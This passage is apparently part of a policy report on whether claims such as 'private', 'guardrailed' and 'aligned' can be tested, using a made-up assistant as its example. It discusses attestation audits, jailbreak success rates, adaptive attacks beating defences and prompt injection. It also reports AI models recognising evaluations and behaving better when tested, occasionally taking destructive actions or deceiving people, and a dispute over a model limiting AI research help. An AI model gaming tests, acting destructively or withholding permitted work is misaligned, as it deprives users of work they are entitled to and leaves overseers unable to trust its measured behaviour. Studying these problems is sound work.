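| Confidential computing | The company that runs the server | Anyone who defeats the hardware or exploits a flaw in the software |

Encryption in transit offers the least protection, and almost every website has it. End-to-end encryption offers much more when two people exchange messages, because the company carries the messages but can't read them. An assistant has to read a message to summarise it, so the assistant is one of the ends. If Larkdesk runs on its maker's ordinary servers, the maker can read everything, however strong the encryption on the way there. The FTC made a related complaint about Zoom's video calls.

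A zero data retention contract helps only after Larkdesk has sent its answer. While Larkdesk is processing the prompt, its maker can still read it, and the customer has to trust the maker to discard it afterwards.

Processing on the device is the easiest of the five to test, since anyone can disconnect the device and see whether the feature still works. But many products mix local and remote processing. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested Apple's AI features on a Mac. Proofreading ran on the Mac, but summarising text and drafting quick email replies used Apple's servers. Apple's software chose between the two in the background and had no setting to keep everything local.

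Data on a device also needs protection from the rest of the device. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a sealed compartment for AI data on Android phones, which Google introduced in October 2026. Google designed the compartment to protect personal data even if an attacker takes over the phone's main operating system.

### How a server proves what it is running

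Confidential computing uses special processors that encrypt a program's memory while it runs and shut out the machine's operator. The user's device also needs proof, called remote attestation, that it has reached such a machine and that the machine is running the right software.

It relies on fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. Meta's white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), explains how attestation works when someone asks WhatsApp's AI to summarise messages. In simplified form:

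1. Before Meta releases new server software, it sends the software's fingerprint to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which records it in a log.
2. When a server starts, its processor calculates the fingerprint of the first software it loads. That software checks the next layer, and so on up to the program that handles messages.
3. The user's phone contacts the server and sends a random number that it has just generated.
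4. The server creates a new pair of keys for this connection, and the private key never leaves the protected machine. The processor then signs a report that ties the fingerprints to the public key and the random number.
5. The phone checks that the signature traces back to AMD, which made the processor, and that the random number is the one it sent. It also checks that the fingerprints are in Cloudflare's log and that Meta hasn't withdrawn them.
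6. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the messages over a connection that only this server can decrypt. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

The random number stops an impostor from replaying an old report, and the log makes it hard for Meta to give one person's phone special software without leaving a public trace.

But attestation doesn't show that the software is harmless. Suppose Larkdesk's maker logged a version that copied every prompt to its marketing department. Its fingerprint would match the log, so the phone would accept it. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software, preferably its source code. The inspector also needs to compile that code and get exactly the fingerprint in the log, which engineers call a reproducible build. Otherwise, the server might be running different code.

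### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google and Meta followed with similar systems in 2025. All three send requests through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the user's internet address but can't read the request, while the AI company receives the request without the address. This hides the user's identity only as long as the two companies don't compare records.

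| System | Main promise | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple never stores requests and uses them only to answer. | The compiled server software, part of the source code, and a copy of the system for testing |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Nobody except the user can get at the data, including Google. | A public record of the server software's fingerprints, and audit results |
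| Meta's Private Processing | Nobody else can read the messages, including Meta and WhatsApp. | The compiled software, for researchers whom Meta considers eligible, but not the models or their standing instructions |

Dittmar and colleagues checked Apple's system from the user's side by taking apart the software on a Mac and an iPhone. The software followed Apple's published design, with some exceptions. Apple issues one-time tokens so that its servers can recognise a genuine Apple device without identifying its owner, but the researchers used the same token two to five times before it stopped working. They also found that the servers skipped a check described in Apple's documentation, and that someone with certain data could link requests from one device. Apple gives that data only to the server that handles the request.

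None of this let the researchers read anyone's prompts. They also found that earlier questions did not influence later answers, as expected if Apple stores nothing. That is weak evidence, because a server could save prompts without using them. Outsiders also can't confirm that Apple's servers run the source code it publishes, because its builds aren't reproducible.

A researcher at the security company Sentry found a more serious flaw in the software that starts Apple's servers. According to the CVE Program's public record, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to obtain sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and paid the researcher $150,000. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the researcher found it with the testing tools that Apple gives the public. The flaw is a reason not to assume that the system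 is fully secure, but its discovery is evidence that letting outsiders test the system works.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system before launch. The first phase, a study of the overall design, took 21 working days of one person's time, according to the review by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025). NCC Group found that, under certain conditions, the timing of traffic could reveal who a user was. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google rated the risk low because the traffic from the system's many simultaneous users hides any one person's.

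At launch, outsiders had to take much of Google's system on trust. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a user's device checked the first server, and Google's own systems checked the servers behind it. Google published fingerprints, but experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. The company promised to allow this later.

Meta's system has received the most thorough published criticism. The security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits found 21 and 28 issues respectively, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Eight of Trail of Bits' findings were high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the fingerprints left out some of the data the server loaded. A malicious insider could have used that gap to record messages while the phone's checks still succeeded. The attestation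 reports also lacked the random number from step 3, so an attacker who broke into one server could have kept impersonating it.

Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributed the issues to how Meta had built its system and thought the underlying hardware approach was sound, but expected other companies to make the same mistakes. It also found that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing Meta's software.

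The label "uses confidential computing" would have been true of Meta's system both before and after these repairs. A more useful label would name the version reviewers examined and the serious flaws that remain.

### How the promises changed in 2026

Apple has changed where Private Cloud Compute runs. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026 the company announced, in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, that the most demanding tasks would also run on Google's cloud, using NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple promised the same privacy as before and played down concerns about relying on Google's technology, as Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reports.

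Apple's devices will accept only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google machines it uses. But Apple wrote that it would phase in the new system's full protections during a summer preview and publish the updated security guide later in the year. Preview users therefore got a product with a familiar name before all its protections were in place.

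Google plans to change how long Private AI Compute keeps user data. So far, the system has erased everything when a task ended. In September 2026, Google announced a lasting memory that would let an assistant continue a conversation on another device. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Google would store the data encrypted, with the keys held only on the user's devices. If this works as described, Google could keep the data for years without being able to read it, and a court that demanded the data would presumably get only the encrypted version.

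Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software and a new independent audit. Devices will be able to check the software against the record before sending anything, which should give outsiders more to verify than they had in 2025.

In May 2026 Meta extended its promise from summaries to whole conversations by launching Incognito Chat. Google had already fought a lawsuit over its own use of the word "incognito". "No one - not even Meta - can read your conversations," Meta said, as quoted by PPC Land. That claim is far more exact than "private", and a single counterexample would disprove it.

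According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026), the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log meant to help outsiders check Meta's privacy claims. In May, when it looked, thirty sections had never moved past their first entry and ten had not been started. This doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, but it casts doubt on whether the log was working as intended at the time.

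TechRepublic also noticed that Meta's announcement had no separate statement about training. The design implies that Meta can't train on the chats, since a company can't train on what it can't read, but buyers shouldn't have to work that out for themselves.

Meta's white paper, updated in October, acknowledges some limits of the hardware. For example, AMD does not promise to stop certain attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour. Data also travels unencrypted between the current NVIDIA chips when several work together, though Meta considers this data hard to intercept.

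### Which answers an outsider can check

Suppose Larkdesk runs on ordinary servers and its maker replaces the word "private" with this:

> Larkdesk 4.2 sends your prompts to our servers. Our support staff can read a prompt only if you report a problem with it. We delete prompts and answers after 30 days and never train models on them. If you share a chat, only people with the link can open it, and search engines can't find it. A court can order us to keep or hand over anything we still have.

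An outsider could catch the maker in a lie on several of these points, but could confirm few of them.

| Question | What an outsider can try | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it? | Share a chat that contains a made-up phrase and search the web for the phrase | Which employees can open the records |
| Where is it processed? | Disconnect the device, or watch what it sends | Where the data goes after it reaches the first server |
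| How long is it kept? | Ask for a copy of one's data after the deletion date, where the law gives that right | Whether the company has copies it doesn't disclose |
| Does it train models? | Plant a made-up phrase and see whether a later model repeats it | Nearly everything, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it |
| Do people review it? | Very little, unless a reviewer talks | Nearly everything |
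| What can a court compel? | Read the law and published court orders | How the company would respond to a secret order |

An auditor with access to the company's systems could do better by checking deletion records and staff permissions. But the findings would apply only to the period of the audit, and the company could change its practice the following week.

Confidential computing lets evidence replace trust in answering the first question and much of the third, fourth and fifth. If the hardware is secure and the inspected software neither stores prompts nor lets staff see them, the company has no prompts to review or train on. Attestation repeats part of the check at every connection, which an annual audit cannot do. Users still have to trust the chip makers, the relay company and the people who inspected the software. With Google and Meta, they also rely on a small group of auditors and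 approved researchers. None of the three systems yet gives outsiders complete source code that they can rebuild and match to the software running on the servers.

A single pass mark for "private" would therefore combine facts that a tester can establish with promises that no outsider can check. A disclosure rule would suit the word better, letting sellers use it only alongside answers to the six questions. A stricter condition could apply to the claim "not even we can read it", because sellers can be required to support it with attestation, software open to inspection and a record of reviewers' findings.

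## Can "guardrails" and "aligned" be tied to a test?

Testers can measure a model's guardrails if the seller says which kind of guardrails it means, though even an honest seller can't know in advance how they will handle every request. "Aligned" is harder to measure because testers first need to know whose wishes the model should follow.

### Four kinds of guardrail

Sellers use "guardrail" for at least four mechanisms.

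| Guardrail | Example in Larkdesk | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines to write a threatening letter. | The model answers the same request in unfamiliar wording. |
| Input or output filter | A separate program scans the letter and blocks it. | The program misses threats unlike the ones its developers collected. |
| Permission rule | Larkdesk can delete at most ten files at a time. | The harm comes from something the rule allows. |
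| Human approval | Larkdesk asks the user before it sends an email. | A busy user clicks "yes" without reading. |

Permission rules are the easiest to test. If a setting limits deletions to ten files, an inspector can read the setting and then try to delete an eleventh. Human approval is harder to test because it depends on how carefully the person reads each request.

Trained refusals come from the same process that makes chatbots helpful. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. People then rank alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, the first model writes new answers, and the developers adjust it towards those the second model scores highly. If the rankers prefer a refusal whenever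 someone asks for help with a crime, the model learns to refuse.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that this process adapts a model to a job but cannot guarantee safety. Rankers make mistakes, the second model may learn the wrong pattern from their rankings, and nobody can list every harmful thing a model might do. Customers who can retrain a model can also remove its refusals. In one experiment they cite, fewer than 100 training examples were enough, and even harmless extra training weakened the refusals.

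They also cite a mathematical result that no filter can correctly decide in every case whether an output breaks the rules. An imperfect filter can still be useful, and Spelda and Stritecky mention some evidence that filters trained on AI-written examples make models harder to misuse.

The same model can have different guardrails in different products. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards for the test that ended in the Hugging Face break-in. A test of "the model's guardrails" therefore applies only to the version tested, with the safeguards that were switched on.

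### Block rates and false alarms

A filter's block rate is the share of forbidden requests it stops. Its false alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests it stops. Buyers need both, because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate.

Suppose Larkdesk handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are forbidden. A filter with a 99% block rate and a 1% false alarm rate would stop 99 forbidden requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99 of every 100 blocked requests would be legitimate. For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%.

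Developers can usually trade one rate for the other by making the filter stricter or looser. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises an update to the biology safeguards of an earlier version, Fable 5, that "substantially reduces false positives" (false alarms). This helps biologists if the block rate stayed the same, but loosening the filter would also have reduced false alarms.

With a 99% block rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For a block rate *b* and *n* independent attempts, the chance is 1 − *bⁿ*.

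| Block rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the figure. If someone sends an identical request 100 times to a filter that always gives it the same verdict, they have in effect made one attempt, and their chance of success stays at 1%. If Larkdesk's maker suspended accounts after five blocked requests, the chance per account would be about 5%.

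But attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 99.8%. An attacker can also copy someone else's method and succeed on the first try. The 63% figure is therefore probably too low for a determined attacker and too high for someone who repeats one clumsy request.

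### What testers found

Public contests have produced figures of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Consistent with this, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

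Results also depend on how hard the attackers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, directly measures the effort needed to get past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail test would have failed both models and would not have shown the improvement.

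Developers publish results too. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI reads, like the hostile email in the Larkdesk examples. But the best of several weak defences may still be weak, so a buyer also needs the attack success rate and the number of attempts.

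A seller who wanted "guardrailed" to mean something could write this:

> Before Larkdesk 4.2 sends a message, a separate filter checks it for threats. In October an outside laboratory found that the filter stopped 4,950 of 5,000 threatening messages and wrongly stopped 20 of 10,000 ordinary ones. Three experts then tried to get a threat past it, and the first succeeded after 11 hours.

This gives a block rate of 99%, a false alarm rate of 0.2% and a measure of effort. Few sellers would volunteer the last of these in an advertisement. A rule that let sellers use "guardrailed" only beside such results would have to require the expert test specifically, or sellers would publish only the first two figures.

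### Grok's new limits

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were using it to alter photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them undressed or in very little clothing. On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

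Reuters then had nine reporters test the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, in mid-January, a block rate of about 18%. It complied with 29 of 43 in the second round, at the end of the month, a block rate of about 33%.

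Reporters chose the requests and judged the pictures, and 98 requests are too few to estimate what ordinary users would have got. But these figures are too far from what an effective safeguard would produce to be due to chance. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests, so a better filter was possible.

X's announcement might still have been true as written. It covered the Grok account, which posts publicly on X, and Reuters found that the account was producing fewer sexualised pictures than before. The reporters had used the chatbot, which the announcement did not cover. Many people who read that X had fixed Grok presumably didn't notice the difference between the two, so a definition of "guardrailed" should require sellers to list the places where the guardrail does not apply. The FTC had already taken action against the messaging app NGL over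 claims about its AI moderation.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Suppose a salesman tells Larkdesk to assure a customer that a spare part is in stock, although the stock list shows none. If "aligned" means following the user, an aligned Larkdesk writes the message. If it means following the developer's published principles, Larkdesk refuses, provided those principles forbid deceiving other people. If it means serving society, Larkdesk must also weigh the interests of the customer and perhaps of honest competitors, and nobody has written down how to weigh them.

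The second meaning is the easiest to test, because a tester can compare what the model does with what its developer wrote, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. For the first meaning, a tester can ask users whether they got what they wanted, although people sometimes want things that hurt them. The third meaning has no agreed text. Spelda and Stritecky point out that the people whose rankings train these models represent only some social groups, and that companies have not adequately explained how they combine conflicting preferences.

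The first two meanings conflicted in a November 2026 dispute. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that users accused Claude of working against them when they used it for AI research. One of them, Pietro Schirano, had built a tool that rerouted such work from Claude to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesman denied that the company degrades answers about AI research while the model is in use, but said the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training.

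The accusation rests on users' experiences rather than a controlled comparison, so it is weak evidence of sabotage. But the company confirmed that it had deliberately made the model worse at something some customers want. A model with those limits can be perfectly aligned by the developer's standard, but a researcher who pays for help and gets a weaker answer could reasonably call it misaligned. Unlike a filter's refusal, a missing skill also gives the user no sign that a limit exists.

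### What Anthropic measured

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier Claude model. This result came from what Anthropic calls an automated alignment assessment, which counts actions such as deceiving people and cooperating with a user who wants to misuse the model. Doing what the user asked can therefore count against the model, so the assessment leans towards the developer's principles. Anthropic expected a similar result for Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same.

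According to the system card, Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and better than all other previous Claude models except Opus 4.8, which it roughly matched. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 behaved in a more aligned way than other developers' models, but added in the same paragraph that it "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

These statements can all be true, since a model can deceive people less often than its rivals and still occasionally wipe a folder. A buyer who sees "our most aligned model" in an advertisement would learn about the lower rate of deception but not about the wiped folders. The comparison with other companies also needs care, because Anthropic chose what to count, and a test based on one company's idea of good conduct may favour models trained on the same idea.

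"Aligned" and "safe" are different claims, even about the same product. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, notes that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 for alignment but did not design it to be "safe for general use". A well-behaved model that knows a lot about viruses can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. Specialists treat these topics separately. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November system card, has separate headings for safeguards, prompt injection and alignment risk.

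### When a model recognises the test

Any such measurement assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so the cars' emissions on the road were far higher than the official figures. An AI model could also behave better in tests than in use, without anyone planning it, because developers adjust models partly based on how they behave in test-like situations.

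Suppose a model takes a destructive action in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers see a failure rate of 1%. If it recognises all of them, they see no failures, whether the true rate is 0.1% or 50%. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct these underestimates.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mix of tests and real conversations. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

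A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Testers can look for a difference by building tests from real work, or by checking whether the model behaves worse in the tests it fails to recognise. A seller who cites a test result should say which of these the testers did.

Spelda and Stritecky doubt that testing can support a claim of safety, even when the model isn't reacting to the test. They compare the problem to testing ordinary software, where the number of routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A program with 50 yes-or-no decisions in a row can have about a quadrillion routes, so testers try a tiny sample and have to assume that the rest are similar. They think officials demand more than tests can prove, and that companies make up the difference with announcements about responsible development.

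This is a strong argument against calling a model aligned without qualification, but a weaker one against stating how often it failed on a specified set of tasks. Similarly, crash tests help buyers choose between cars even though nobody has tested every possible crash.

### The 2024 benchmark study

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and developers often cite benchmark scores as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether such scores rise simply because models become more capable. They proceeded in three steps:

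1. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical questions.
2. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single scale along which the models differed most. For the 26 chat models, this scale accounted for about 71% of the variation between them, and each model's position on it became its capability score.
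3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give 100%, exactly opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated ones give about 0%.

For comparison, they noted that the general ability tests agreed with one another at an average of 67.5%. They treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Agreement with capability |
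|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer, often cited as alignment | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
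| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues rescored the benchmarks so that a higher figure always meant safer behaviour, so the minus sign for sycophancy means that more capable models flattered users more. A company could have raised its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model, without any safety work, and advertised the result as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind presented a version of one bias benchmark as a safety measure, although its scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

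The table suggests that tests of what a model knows about good behaviour mostly track capability, while tests of how it behaves often do not. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without checking each benchmark.

A benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability can still be useful to a buyer. If more capable models give fewer wrong medical answers, the buyer is safer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues were mainly interested in where safety researchers should focus, not in how buyers should choose products. Their models also ranged from very small to very large, and the correlation could be much weaker among the few leading products that a buyer compares.

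The study is more than two years old, and its figures may not hold for today's models. Its warning has lasted, and the 2026 conference paper *Safety Washing* makes a related complaint about evaluations that overestimate safety. Anthropic's results are a small piece of evidence to the contrary. Mythos 5 topped a general capability ranking at its launch, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's alignment assessment. The assessment therefore seems to measure something besides capability, though one pair of models can't establish that.

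### A definition tied to one benchmark

Suppose a law let sellers write "aligned" if their model scored above 8 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Larkdesk's maker could qualify by renting a larger model, so "aligned" would in effect mean "capable". It could also train on questions like the ones in the test, which would raise the score without changing the assistant's behaviour in other situations.

Choosing the sycophancy benchmark instead would cause the opposite problem. In the 2024 data, weaker models tended to do better on it, so a careful maker might lose the right to use the word by improving its product. The benchmark also doesn't test for other harms, so a model could do well on it and still delete a user's files.

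A better definition would name the behaviours and the standard, and make the seller use tasks it has not seen:

> Larkdesk 4.2 follows the account holder's instructions unless our published rules forbid it. In October an outside laboratory gave it 2,000 simulated office tasks that we had not seen. Larkdesk deceived someone in 6 of them and sent or deleted something without permission in 11. The laboratory found no sign that Larkdesk behaved better when it recognised a test.

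A tester could check every sentence of this claim, although the last one reports only a failure to find something. The laboratory would need to write new tasks for each version, because the old ones would soon become known, and say how closely the tasks resembled customers' work. The claim does not cover whether Larkdesk serves society, and no test could show that until somebody decided what "serves society" meant. A seller with only these results should therefore not use "aligned" without the claim's first sentence.

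### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its most quoted line is "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public after quietly weakening its safety pledges.

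The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, also worked on the 2024 benchmark study. *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *'Not a safe AI company'* notes that the signers rarely agree about AI and include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026). Some have founded or run other AI companies, so not all signers are disinterested.

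Constantin also reports the organisers' charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, in February dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The press release, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes a gap between this conduct and the company's branding.

Anthropic's replies have been general. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safer, and remains true to its vision. Chief executive Dario Amodei spoke at the stock exchange the day after the statement appeared. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's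 systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure."

The two sides are mostly talking about different things. The charges concern the company's plans, pledges and lobbying, not whether Claude leaks a customer's files or follows instructions in a hostile email. Someone could accept Anthropic's measurements showing that its model behaves better than rival models and still think the company is reckless to build more powerful ones. A cautious company could also sell a product with a bad filter.

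Khlaaf, one of the critics of "safety revisionism", says in an article on the AI Now Institute's website that Anthropic's policies have concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of harm from today's chatbots, such as ordinary errors. This complaint does concern the product. If Khlaaf is right, a buyer who hears "safety" from Anthropic may be thinking of a different danger from the one the company works on hardest.

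Anthropic is more careful when the law requires it to describe risks. In its prospectus for investors, quoted by NPR, the company warns that there is "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate. At the stock exchange, Amodei spoke of "an obsession with safety" in the company's DNA. Both statements can be true, because a company can be obsessed with safety and still fail to achieve it, but far more people will hear Amodei's remark than read the prospectus.

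Outsiders can grade a company's conduct, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) does. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades cover matters such as how each company assesses risk, so a customer could not tell from a good grade whether a particular assistant is safe to connect to an inbox. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement against Anthropic, which a company unhappy with its grade could cite to question the index's impartiality.

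A marketing rule could require sellers to say which of the two meanings they intend. A seller advertising "a safe assistant" would then need test results for the product, while one calling itself "a safety-first company" would need commitments that an outsider could check. A promise to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release would qualify, because anyone could compare the dates. Amodei's promise to wait as long as necessary would not, because only the company can say when it is confident.

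## Have standards bodies agreed on definitions?

Standards bodies have not agreed on definitions of the four words. One European standard defines "guardrails", and a draft describes "AI alignment" without listing it as a formal term. Several documents define "privacy", but in different ways. None of the documents compared below defines "sandbox".

### How a word enters a standard

The international organisations ISO and IEC write AI standards together. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committees. Many of these experts work for companies. Other international organisations can also take part.

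ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 22989, is their dictionary of AI terms. They first published it in July 2022, before generative AI became popular, and have since been adding terms for it. That project shows how a new term gets in:

1. Someone proposes the work and the member bodies agree to take it on. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German standards body's project page, this amendment began on 24 May 2024.
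2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The member bodies comment and vote. Voting on ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), the draft amendment, ran from 25 August to 17 November 2025.
4. The committee deals with the comments, and ISO and IEC publish the result. They forecast publication for 17 March 2027.
5. The committee revises the text as the field changes. It began a second amendment in October 2025, while the member bodies were still voting on the first.

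The first amendment will have taken almost 34 months if it appears on time. In that period, Larkdesk's maker would release more than 30 versions if it released one every month.

A term that standards bodies approve can spread widely. European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged in June 2023, which obliged the national bodies of 34 countries to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies can still ignore it. The European committee responsible for the amendment is also writing the standards meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and would presumably start from the same vocabulary.

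ETSI, another European standards body, works faster. In April 2025, it published security requirements for AI as a technical specification, a less formal kind of document. It then put a revised text through a formal approval procedure from 8 September to 8 December. National standards organisations voted to approve it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026). The revised text became ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) (EN 304 223). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

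### The four words in three documents

The table compares ISO/IEC 22989 and its draft amendment with the ETSI standard and with ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a separate vocabulary for information technology in general.

| Word | ISO/IEC 22989 and draft amendment | ISO/IEC *Trustworthiness* | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | No definition | No definition | Absent |
| Guardrailed | No definition | No definition | Defines "guardrails" |
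| Private | Uses "privacy" without defining it | Defines "privacy" | Uses "privacy" without defining it |
| Aligned | Draft describes "AI alignment" but does not list it as a term | No definition | Uses "alignment" without defining it |

ETSI defines **guardrails** as "predefined constraints or rules" that limit an AI system's outputs and behaviour, "ensuring safety, reliability, and alignment with ethical or operational guidelines". Larkdesk's limit of ten deletions at a time clearly fits this definition. A trained refusal fits less well, because it is a learned behaviour rather than a predefined rule.

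The word "ensuring" causes a bigger problem. Read literally, it excludes any filter that lets a single threat through, but a looser reading includes any filter installed for safety, even one that hardly works. The definition therefore confuses the presence of a filter with the outcome buyers hope for, as advertisements do, and specifies no block rate that testers could check.

The draft amendment calls AI alignment an "endeavour" to make the use and outcomes of AI match human values and expectations. An endeavour can fail, so a company's staff could be doing alignment by this description while its model deceived customers. The draft refers only to "humans", which doesn't settle whether Larkdesk should follow the employer or the staff. Member bodies could still have changed the wording after the vote.

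ETSI's standard never defines "privacy", but it includes a disclosure rule that is more useful to a buyer than most definitions. The operator of an AI system must tell users, "in an accessible way", where and how it will use, access and store their data. ETSI's examples are retraining a model and review by employees, which are two of the six questions covered by the word "private". The rule doesn't explicitly cover how long the operator keeps the data or what a court could demand. The standard mentions retention time elsewhere, but only as something developers should record in their technical documentation.

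**Sandbox.** ETSI requires some of what a sandbox does without using the word. Developers must separate the environments where they build and tune models, and an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. The first rule protects the development environments but doesn't cover code that Larkdesk runs for a customer. The second could reduce the damage from a hostile email, but an assistant that sends email still needs permission to send it.

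The four words describe qualities of a product, whereas a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, names attacks on AI and the defences against them. The ETSI standard lists this taxonomy as a reference. A seller can promise that a limit holds "even if a hostile email tricks the model" only if the seller and the tester mean the same attack. The ETSI standard mentions such attacks in its introduction as "indirect prompt injection" but doesn't define them.

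### One family of standards, several meanings

When a committee defines a word, a related document may define it differently. In about 2022, a working group of the ISO/IEC AI committee (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3) set out the competing definitions side by side in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* so that the committee could make them more consistent.

"Autonomy" had three definitions. Under one, a system is autonomous if it can change its own goal or intended use without outside control. Under another, it only has to work for long periods without human intervention. If Larkdesk sorted email all night, it would be autonomous under the second definition but not the first.

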